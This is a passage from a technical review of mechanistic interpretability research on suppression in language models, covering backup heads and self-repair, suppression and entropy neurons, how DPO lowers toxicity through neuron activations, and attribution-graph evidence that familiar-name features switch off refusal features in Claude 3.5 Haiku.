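A graded intervention offers a further test. A head that switches on only in an emergency should do nothing until the name movers' signal is nearly gone, while a head under constant suppression should become more active with every small reduction. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by moving a component's activation in steps between its value on one prompt and its value on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. They call the position on this scale the dose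 λ, where 1 is the intact model, 0 is halfway and −1 is the partner's value. They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later component:

contribution = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 downstream neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and the fitted lines predicted responses at doses left out of the fit reasonably well. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, so they contributed more as the signal weakened. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with a negative slope. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked on the true-or-false task. They conclude that self-repair releases opposition that is always present.

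This is evidence against an emergency switch, but a negative slope doesn't distinguish gating from subtraction. As λ falls from 1 to 0, a negative head with a contribution of −2λ goes from −2 to 0. Over the same range, a backup head with a contribution of 2 − 1.5λ goes from 0.5 to 2. Both slopes are negative, and only the contribution at λ = 1 shows that the first head was subtracting and the second was nearly quiet.

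Increasing and decreasing only the signal that the name movers send to a particular backup head's query, on ordinary prompts, would show whether they gate that head. If more signal lowers the head's attention to "Mary" and less signal raises it, the name movers are gating it. The experiment with extra copies of 9.9's output covers half of this test. Together with the weights, it makes gating the better explanation for the backup heads in layers 10 and 11 as a group. The two backup heads in layer 9 can only be redundant with respect to the name movers.

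### Does dropout explain it?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Training this way favors models with spare heads that can take over when others are switched off.

McGrath and colleagues say that their results disprove this, because their Chinchilla model was trained without any form of dropout and still repairs itself. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, and they show both self-repair and copy suppression. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still have made it stronger in GPT-2 small. We can't tell from the weaker copy suppression in Pythia, because those models also differ from GPT-2 in having separate embedding and output matrices.

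It is puzzling that a model trained without dropout would use parameters to compensate for ablations, which never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful, but they have no direct evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda propose that self-repair is a side effect of how models divide up work. On this view, several heads in successive layers can do the same job. The first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from doing it too. Ablating the first head removes this signal, so a later head does the job. This would explain why the backup heads respond to something other than the column for "Mary".

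Some heads behave as if they wrote such a signal. When Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the head's own input, the head contributed less. Other heads became more active under the same treatment. Rushing and Nanda also report that induction heads and the heads that copy information from the previous token don't seem to have backups, so the proposal doesn't cover every kind of head.

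## MLP neurons that lower scores and neurons that switch other parts off

Single MLP neurons can also suppress in either way. Some directly lower the scores of a group of tokens, while others change an attention head's query so that the head outputs almost nothing. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found both kinds by looking for unusual patterns in the weights.

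### Suppression neurons

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the output matrix gives the amount the neuron changes each token's logit per unit of activation. If the neuron affects only a particular group of tokens, most of these amounts are close to zero and a few are far from it.

Such neurons can be identified by the kurtosis and skew of their effects on token scores across the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has heavy tails, and skew is negative when the longer tail is on the negative side. A neuron that lowers the scores of 100 out of 50,000 tokens by 1 and doesn't change the others has a kurtosis of about 498 and a skew of about −22, compared with 3 and 0 for a bell curve. Gurnee and colleagues call neurons with high kurtosis and negative skew suppression neurons, and those with high kurtosis and positive skew prediction neurons. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 medium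 lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third type, partition neurons, raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest.

The weights are enough here because a strongly active GELU neuron always adds its output vector and never subtracts it.

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds. In all five, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, then the pattern shifts suddenly to suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models, which have separate embedding and output matrices, gave largely the same result, so the pattern isn't just a result of GPT-2 using one matrix for both.

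Individual neurons are much less consistent across seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model had activations that closely matched those of neurons in the four models trained from other seeds. Nearly all the matching neurons in later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token is one that they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a token is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better calibrated estimate than one neuron could. Head 10.7 also subtracts from tokens that the model already predicts. The neurons' timing is only a correlation, so we can't infer from it how much they improve the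 predictions. These neurons may also cause some of the erasure by MLP layers seen in self-repair.

### Neurons that turn an attention head off

Attention heads often put nearly all their weight on the first token, which in these experiments is a fixed marker that opens every text. The marker carries no information about the text, and the median head in GPT-2 medium writes a vector 19.4 times smaller when it attends there than when it attends to an average token. If we treat that small vector as zero, the head's output is

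write = (1 − a₁) × (the head's weighted average over the other positions)

where a₁ is the weight on the first token. Raising a₁ from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the output ten times smaller. If nothing but the first token's score changes, the balance among the other positions stays the same. The S-inhibition heads, by contrast, change the balance between two names.

An attention-deactivation neuron raises a₁ by writing into the head's query. To find such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues scored every pair of a neuron and a later head:

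h = (v W_Q) · k₁

Here v is the neuron's output vector scaled to length 1, W_Q is the head's query matrix and k₁ is the key of the first token. Activating the neuron should make the head less active if the score is positive and more active if it is negative. The scores were compared with those of random vectors.

They then tested the layer 4 neuron that scored highest for head 5.0 by removing the neuron's output from this head's input only. Where the neuron had been active, the head then attended less to the first token and its output grew. The neuron had been suppressing the head's output, which is upstream gating. They found the same kind of effect in five more examples. These tests measured the size of the head's output, not the logits, so they don't show which predictions the gating changes.

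Direct logit attribution can miss both the neuron and the head. The neuron's output only has to point along the direction that W_Q matches with k₁, which need not overlap with any token's output column. The head scores close to zero because it writes so little. You also can't tell from the neuron's weights which tokens it suppresses, because that depends on what the head would have copied from the text.

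Some neurons appear to combine both forms. When Gerstner and Schütze applied the same score to OLMo-7B, many of the high-scoring neurons were also partition neurons, which move logits directly. Neuron 30.9996 lowers the logits of unusual tokens when the residual stream contains them, and its weights suggest that it also deactivates 15 heads in the next layer. Direct logit attribution would detect only the first effect.

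### Gated neurons that weaken what they read

Suppression neurons are harder to identify in newer models. A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so the sign of the skew no longer shows whether the neuron raises or lowers its tokens. Gerstner and Schütze instead compare what a neuron reads with what it writes, by calculating the cosine between its input weights k and output vector v, and between its gate weights g and v. They treat a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as no match.

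| Class | k and v | g and v | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | match | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | no match | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite directions | match | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite directions | no match | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | no match | match | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | no match | no match | 192,377 | 54.6% |

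Neurons in the two depletion classes weaken a direction that they detect. In the conditional class, the gate responds to a different direction, so a neuron might weaken the direction for "review" only when the model is predicting a verb.

In all 12 models studied, the median cosine between k and v is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along or against a direction that they read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11, where conditional enrichment dominates. A cluster close to depletion appears only in layers 25 to 27. Conditional depletion is most common in the OLMo models. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, it peaks in layer 9, where it accounts for 1,418 of 8,192 neurons (17%). In GPT-2, most neurons that write against their own input are in early layers, so the pattern doesn't hold for older architectures.

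A depletion neuron could be a suppressor that reacts to its target, because its activation depends on how strongly the direction is present. But if the stream contains the opposite of "review", a conditional depletion neuron with an open gate adds "review" back. Weakening a direction also differs from lowering a token's score. Of the 410 suppression neurons that Gerstner and Schütze count in OLMo-7B, only one is in a depletion class. That count is uncertain because they had to guess each neuron's usual sign from the similarity of k and g, a method they describe as not very trustworthy.

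Neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B shows why the guess can fail. It is a depletion neuron in the last layer, and its output vector closely matches the output column for "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded the signs of its gate input and of x · k on about 20 million tokens:

- **Gate input positive, x · k negative (67.7% of tokens).** The neuron subtracts its output vector and so lowers "again". In the strongest cases, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".
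- **Both negative (17.3%).** The slightly closed gate reverses the sign, so the activation is positive and the neuron raises "again". In the strongest cases "again" is often the right answer, as after "once".

The neuron thus writes against "again" at most positions but supports it in some places where it belongs.

Closed gates may matter more widely. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, ablated only the negative inputs of a small group of neurons with unusual output distributions. This mainly harmed the model's grammar. A control ablation that raised perplexity by the same amount did more damage to other abilities.

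### When most gates are closed by default

Upstream gating makes a neuron inactive, but most neurons are inactive most of the time anyway. In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the median neuron has a positive activation at only 7.6% of positions, compared with 48% in a copy with random weights. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* attributes this to the residual stream's average direction. A neuron's average input is the dot product of its weights with the average normalised stream, plus a learned bias. In the middle layers of Phi-2, the dot product is typically negative, with a magnitude about 50 times that of the bias.

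The study tested whether this direction suppresses the neurons' activations by removing or rescaling the stream's component along it and counting the activations above 0.5. The table shows the change in their share, in percentage points.

| Component along the average direction | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | +10.3 | +8.6 | +7.5 |
| Halved | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.1 |
| Increased by half | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
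| Doubled | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Control: same amount subtracted along a random direction | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

Before the change, about 1% of activations in layer 10 were above 0.5, and removing the component multiplied this share by about nine. Doubling the component had a small effect because few neurons were left to switch off. In the random-weight copy, no result changed by more than 0.3 points.

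Some of this firing could come from normalisation, because removing a component shrinks the stream. The study checked this at layer 10 by moving the removed amount onto a random direction, which keeps the stream's size about the same. Firing still rose by 7.8 points. When the study instead moved it onto layer 18's average direction, which is nearly parallel to the removed component, firing rose by only 0.3 points. So the component's direction keeps the neurons closed.

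Text that repeats a single token over and over has the same effect without any editing. Normalisation shrinks the average component, and the share of positive activations in layer 24 rises from 8.7% to 79.1%.

Removing and doubling the component gave similar results in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. An analysis of weights and average activations found the mechanism in six of eight models. The two exceptions were OPT models, in which a bias in the normalisation layer cancels the average component. They were the only ones of the eight that use ReLU, so the cause could be ReLU or something else about OPT. The replacement test covered one layer of one model.

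A high rank correlation between a neuron's average input and how often it fires is nearly automatic, because a distribution with a higher mean usually has more of its values above zero. According to the study, the observed correlation of about 0.95 is therefore not strong evidence. The correlation is still 0.87 to 0.93 after shuffling the averages among the neurons and shifting each neuron's inputs to match.

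Taken literally, the definition of upstream gating would count every component that writes along the average direction as gating almost every later neuron. The term is more useful if it covers only suppressors that keep a neuron closed on a prompt where the neuron would otherwise have opened. Suppose the average direction contributes −1.25 to a gate's input, which is close to the median in layer 10 of Phi-2. The table shows three possible neurons, ignoring normalisation.

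| Evidence for the neuron's concept | Suppressor's write | Gate input | Gate input without the suppressor | Gate input without the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| +2 | −1.5 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

All three neurons have the same gate input, and all three open if we remove the average direction. The first is closed because it receives little evidence. The second has a suppressor but would have stayed closed without it. Only the third would have opened without its suppressor. Removing the average direction therefore isn't enough to show that a silent neuron is suppressed. We need to remove the specific suppressor on that prompt and see whether the neuron opens.

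### Entropy neurons

Another type of neuron acts through the last normalisation, which divides the stream by its spread, σ. Component T's contribution to the logit difference is therefore

t · (u_correct − u_wrong) / σ

If a neuron doubles σ, every component's term halves, and logits of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1. With only those two tokens, the higher-scoring token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73, but that token still ranks first. The output's entropy rises, so Gurnee and colleagues named such neurons entropy neurons.

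The first example was neuron 23.945 in GPT-2 medium. It had one of the largest weight norms in the model, yet its output vector's effect varied less across the logits than any other neuron's. Fixing its activation at high values greatly increased σ and usually raised the entropy, but hardly changed the correct token's rank. Neuron 22.2882 writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy. Raising the activation of 23.945 sometimes lowered the entropy instead, possibly because the residual stream already pointed in the opposite direction.

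Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how such a large write can leave the logits almost unchanged. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the output matrix maps about a dozen directions in it to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, which increases the stream's norm without favouring any token.

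To confirm that the effect depends on normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ fixed. Fixing σ made little difference to the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

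This kind of suppression fits neither definition. The neuron doesn't subtract, because the vector it writes has almost no component along any token's output column. It doesn't gate the earlier components either, because they all stay active and write the same vectors as before. Direct logit attribution misses the effect because it usually holds σ fixed.

Stolfo and colleagues also found that entropy neurons make the model less confident when it continues a repeated sequence. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the prompt, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. Where the model had originally given neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt, it switched to the answer in the prompt on 2.5% of those prompts, compared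 with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Where it had originally given the true answer, it switched on only 0.4%, compared with 0.2%. In Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons caused 6.2% of the first group to switch, while in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B the overall effect was less distinct from that of ablating random neurons.

Rescaling alone can't explain these switches, because the models always chose the highest-scoring token, and dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which token that is. The switches must come from the small part of the neurons' writes that reaches the logits, or from a bias added after the scaling in models that have one.

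## Toxic output after preference training: both forms in one model

Suppression can also come from further training, which developers use to stop a model from producing unwanted text such as insults. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, making the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original to limit how far the trained model moves away from the original.

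Preference training suppresses toxic output through many small weight changes across the network. Researchers can compare the trained model with the original to see what each component did before the suppression existed.

### Toxic neurons that fire less

Lee and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 medium. They first trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream, and it distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The probe is a single direction in the stream. They then looked for the MLP neurons whose output vectors align most closely with that direction, and found neurons that promote swear words and insults.

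An automated rater scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen because they draw very toxic text from language models. The average toxicity fell from 0.453 before DPO to 0.208 after it.

The training hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic neurons' input and output weights, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The toxic neurons' activations still fell, so the residual stream feeding into them must have changed. At layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic neurons, the stream had shifted in a consistent direction, and that neuron was active on fewer prompts. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly approximates DPO as adding one roughly fixed direction to the hidden state.

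In this account, the suppression is upstream gating, with earlier layers keeping the toxic neurons from firing. Lee and colleagues also showed that the original behaviour can be restored, as expected if training leaves those neurons in place and only prevents their activation.

They traced the shift to earlier MLP layers, where most output vectors had moved slightly in the opposite direction to the shift. This can produce the shift because most GPT-2 neurons have a small negative activation at any given moment, which reverses the sign of what they write. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training moves its output vector by −1 unit along some direction, what the neuron writes moves by +0.1 units along that direction. Thousands of such changes can add up to a noticeable shift. But this evidence compares only directions, so it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the MLP layers and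 how much from attention.

The drop in toxicity alone can't confirm the gating account. Before using DPO, Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer's residual stream in the original model. This direct negative write, made by hand, lowered toxicity to 0.245, not far from the 0.208 after DPO.

The lower activations can't confirm it either. Lee and colleagues averaged them over 20 generated tokens, and a neuron that responds to swearing activates less once the model stops swearing. The cleaner text could therefore have caused some of the drop. Testing whether the drop causes the cleaner text requires imposing the drop on the original model.

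### Silencing only the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran this test on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They applied DPO to each model and recorded every neuron's average activation after training. In the original model, they then set chosen neurons to these averages and measured the toxicity of its continuations. If DPO works by silencing toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should lower toxicity about as much as DPO does.

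The patches used two sets of neurons. One set contained the 256 neurons whose output vectors align most closely with the toxicity probe. The other contained only those neurons whose ten most promoted tokens included a toxic one, as judged by GPT-4o. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each patch reproduced.

| Model | Neurons with toxic tokens | Share of DPO's reduction | Share from the top 256 neurons |
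|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.6% | 16.5% |

Gating contributes to the effect in GPT-2 medium, but it explains at most about a quarter of it there and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma.

Other estimates vary with the method. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8% of the reduction to toxic neurons that DPO deactivates. An earlier version of the patching study, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), gives 4.9%, calculated from projections onto the probe. Ablation may give a higher figure because it removes a neuron's contribution completely, while DPO only weakens it. Projections count only what a neuron writes along the probe, not its effects on later layers. All the estimates leave most of the reduction unexplained.

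Removing toxic neurons altogether doesn't reduce toxicity much either. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, set the activations of the 500 most toxic neurons to zero, and toxicity fell by 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They conclude that the remaining neurons can together produce toxic content, even though none looks especially toxic on its own.

### Four groups of neurons

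To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much every neuron's write along the probe changed during training:

Δ = (m_before v_before − m_after v_after) · W / ‖W‖

Here m is the neuron's average activation, v is its output vector and W is the probe. A positive Δ means the neuron now writes less towards toxicity or more against it. Since the output vectors barely changed, nearly all of Δ comes from changes in the activations.

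In each model, between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive Δ, while the others moved towards toxicity. DPO's net effect is the small difference between the summed changes in these two groups, both of which are large. Training also did not selectively affect the toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.004 between a neuron's alignment with the probe and its change in activation.

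They sorted the neurons with a positive Δ into four groups. The first letter of a group's name shows whether the output vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and the second shows whether the activation was positive (P) or negative (N) before training. The table uses invented numbers to show how each group works.

| Group | v along the probe | Activation before and after | Write along the probe before and after |
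|---|---|---|---|
| TP | +0.5 | 0.60, then 0.40 | +0.30, then +0.20 |
| AN | −0.5 | −0.10, then −0.06 | +0.05, then +0.03 |
| TN | +0.5 | −0.06, then −0.10 | −0.03, then −0.05 |
| AP | −0.5 | 0.40, then 0.60 | −0.20, then −0.30 |

Neurons in group AN have output vectors that point away from toxicity, but their negative activations reverse these vectors, so the neurons push slightly towards toxicity. Duan and colleagues observed the same reversal when they multiplied output vectors by the output matrix. Vectors they had classed as non-toxic promoted toxic words when the activation was negative.

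The negative activations come from smooth activation functions. A GELU neuron with an input of −2 has an activation of about −0.05, and raising the input to −1 makes it about −0.16. If the neuron's output vector points towards toxicity, this change makes it suppress toxicity more strongly, although most researchers would call the neuron inactive at both inputs. In GPT-2 medium, 87% of neurons had a negative average activation before training, compared with about half in the other three models.

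The groups depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues also tried using three directions in GPT-2 medium, corresponding roughly to curses, mild insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the output vectors pointed along at least one of these directions and against another, so the same neuron could belong to different groups for different kinds of toxicity.

### Silencing and opposition

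Yang and colleagues pair the groups by the direction of their output vectors. Activations fall in TP and TN, whose vectors point towards toxicity, and rise in AP and AN, whose vectors point away from it. To distinguish gating from subtraction, we need to pair the groups differently, by the sign of the write. This second pairing is an interpretation of their results and isn't in their paper.

**Silencing (TP and AN).** These neurons push the output towards toxicity before training, and do so less afterwards. Their weights hardly change, so the reduction comes mostly from a change in their input. This is upstream gating, although it usually weakens the neurons rather than switching them off.

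**Opposition neurons (TN and AP)** already suppress toxicity through direct negative writes before training, and they do so more strongly afterwards. Training strengthens them by changing their input, which is also how it affects the other kind of neuron.

These groups do not perfectly separate the two forms, because Yang and colleagues assigned neurons to them by activation before training. A TP neuron whose activation goes from 0.05 to −0.05 therefore counts as silenced, even though it ends up opposing toxicity.

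They then patched the groups into the original model one after another. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores. These come from a different automated rater than the one Lee and colleagues used, which is one reason the values for GPT-2 medium differ from theirs.

| Condition | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
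| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch TP | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Patch TP and AN | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Patch TP, AN and TN | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Patch all four | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The fourth row gives the effect of silencing alone. In Gemma-2-2B, DPO lowers toxicity by 0.488 − 0.245 = 0.243. Patching TP and AN lowers it by 0.488 − 0.337 = 0.151, which is 62% of DPO's reduction. The share is about 98% for GPT-2 medium, 63% for Mistral-7B and only 12% for Llama-3.1-8B.

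Silencing neurons is therefore enough to reproduce nearly all of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, the model in which Lee and colleagues proposed the gating account. But the silenced neurons include many besides the toxic ones that Lee and colleagues identified. Patching TP alone gives 41% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and more than half of the effect appears only after adding AN, whose output vectors point away from toxicity.

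In Llama, silencing has little effect until the opposing neurons also change. The number of neurons doesn't explain this difference from the other models, since TP and AN make up 51% of the neurons with a positive Δ in Llama and between 57% and 60% in the others.

Patching all four groups achieves 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama, 94% in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2 medium. Yang and colleagues suggest that patching exceeds DPO in the last two models because it leaves out the neurons that training moved towards toxicity. To check this, they patched only those neurons, and toxicity rose in all four models.

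Small changes can have such large effects because the writes towards and against toxicity nearly cancel. Suppose they total +500 and −495, for a net of +5. Weakening the first by 1% and strengthening the second by 1% gives +495 and about −500, so the net becomes about −5. Yang and colleagues made similar changes to the original models, without using activations from the trained ones. Among the 55% of neurons most similar to the probe, they weakened writes towards toxicity by 1% and strengthened writes against it by 1%. In all four models, toxicity fell to or below the level DPO had reached.

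Yang and colleagues also scored how well the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real text. In GPT-2 medium, this score fell from 0.193 to 0.170 after patching all four groups, but was 0.195 after DPO. Some of the extra reduction in toxicity from patching may therefore come from generally worse text.

### Why the percentages aren't shares

In the patching results, the percentage for each group depends on which groups the researchers patched before it, so the results don't support the conclusion that DPO in Gemma is 62% gating and 38% subtraction.

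Suppose that a model produces a toxic word whenever the total along the probe is above 0, and that silencing and opposition each lower this total by 4.

| Starting total | Silencing only | Opposition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, not toxic | −1, not toxic | −5, not toxic |
| 6 | 2, toxic | 2, toxic | −2, not toxic |

The two changes contribute equally whether the starting total is 3 or 6. But when they are made one at a time, the first appears to cause the whole effect if the total is 3, and the second appears to if it is 6. Real models have this kind of threshold in these experiments because the highest-scoring token was always chosen, so lowering a toxic word's score doesn't change the text until another word scores higher.

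Yang and colleagues always patched TP first, then AN, TN and AP. Llama's 12% could therefore mean that silencing matters little in that model, or that it contributes half of the suppression but doesn't move many words below the threshold by itself. Patching TN and AP without the other two groups would help decide between these explanations, since it would give the last number needed for the interaction term from the toy networks.

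The existing data contain signs of interaction. In Mistral, TP contains roughly 70,000 neurons, and patching all of them lowers toxicity by only 0.005. Patching AN as well lowers it by a further 0.195. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with the probe lowers it by 0.052, about ten times as much as patching all of TP. The two sets don't fully overlap, because the 256 can include neurons with negative activations, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with separate contributions that add up.

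The patching method adds another uncertainty because it replaces an activation that varies from token to token with a constant average. A neuron that fires strongly just before a swear word loses that burst, whether the average comes from before or after training. Patching in the averages from before training would show how much of the reduction comes from removing this variation.

Yang and colleagues report Mistral's toxicity after DPO as 0.191 in their main results but 0.221 in an appendix table. With the second value, silencing would achieve 70% of DPO's reduction in toxicity instead of 63%.

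### What a search from toxic neurons can find

Gating normally hides the neurons it suppresses. Lee and colleagues found them because they had already identified the toxic neurons in the original model, where they were still active, and could check the same neurons after training. The original model served as the comparison run without the suppressor.

The same starting point, a list of neurons whose output vectors point towards toxicity, also hid the opposition. Such a list can't include AP, the group that writes against toxicity with a positive activation. It also leaves out AN, so it misses part of the silencing. A researcher who checks only whether the listed neurons have become less active can find evidence for gating but can't find these other changes.

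The list can include TN neurons, which counteract toxicity more strongly when their activation drops. In GPT-2 medium, most of the 100 neurons most aligned with the probe had slightly negative average activations both before and after DPO. If such a neuron goes from −0.05 to −0.10, its effect against toxicity doubles, though the drop is easy to mistake for silencing.

Yang and colleagues found the opposition to toxicity by calculating how much each neuron writes towards or against the toxicity probe's direction, and comparing the two models. They included every neuron, regardless of what its output vector promoted. The method works like direct logit attribution, with the probe in place of a token's output column. It can show that a neuron writes less towards toxicity or more against it, but not which earlier component changed the neuron's input.

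## Known names that switch off "I can't answer" in Claude and Gemma

Lee and colleagues could find silenced toxic neurons because they had the original model for comparison. With only one model, researchers can compare two prompts instead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared questions about famous and unknown people in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found features that make the model decline to answer, and other features that respond to known names and switch the first ones off.

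### Attribution graphs

The study traces the model's computation with attribution graphs, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes. Single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the method trains a new set of units, called features, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. Its activation is the dot product of the stream with its input weights, or zero if this falls below a learned threshold. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 are active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it.

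The model with features in place of its MLP layers is the replacement model. For each prompt, the method adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

edge from s to t = aₛ × w

aₛ is the activation of the source feature s, and w measures how well the vector s writes matches the input weights of the target feature t, including any copies of that vector that attention heads carry to other positions. A feature's input is the sum of all the edges into it. A negative edge lowers this input, and if the input drops below the feature's threshold, the feature switches off, which is upstream gating. A negative edge directly to a token's logit is subtraction.

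A full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the features and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

A graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same output as the real model by different means. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged more in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. Their examples can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how common it is.

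### The "can't answer" features

Without chat formatting, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone of that name, so it guesses. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to finetuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

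They computed a graph for the first token of the apology. Features related to sports were promoting the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features had more influence and promoted the apology. In other texts, these features are active where an assistant questions the premise of a request or says that it lacks information. On the Batkin prompt, they received positive input from two sources:

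- **The chat format.** Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant connect directly to the "can't answer" features.
- **The unfamiliar name.** The words "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which in turn promote "can't answer".

The first connection suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default in every chat. If so, something has to switch them off whenever the model answers.

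Lindsey and colleagues then asked the same question about Michael Jordan, which Haiku answers with "Basketball". Every "can't answer" feature was either inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

### A familiar name without a known answer

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. When a user asks for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku's answer is "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When the user asks for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it responds that it can't confidently name one.

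On the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active, and the "can't answer" features promoted the apology. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited both "unknown name" and "can't answer". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the familiar name keeps Haiku from declining, even though it lacks the answer. Once it starts answering, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field is a reasonable guess.

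On this account, the inhibition depends on how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned the particular fact. The evidence comes from a single hallucination, so we can't infer how many wrong answers about familiar people arise this way. It is also unclear how the model classifies an answer as known.

### Switching the features on and off

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the activations of features in the real model:

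| Question about | Normal answer | Features changed | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Apology | "Known answer" and "known entity" activated | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | "Known answer" inhibited | Sometimes a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | "Unknown name" activated | No refusal |
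| Josh Batson | Apology | "Known answer" activated | A hallucinated answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | "Known answer" and "known entity" strongly inhibited | Eventually a refusal |

The last two rows are the best evidence for gating because the researchers also report how the target features changed. On the Batson prompt, activating "known answer" lowered the activation of "can't answer" and "unknown name", and activating it more strongly lowered them further. On the Karpathy prompt, inhibiting the "known answer" and "known entity" features raised the activation of "can't answer" and "unknown name".

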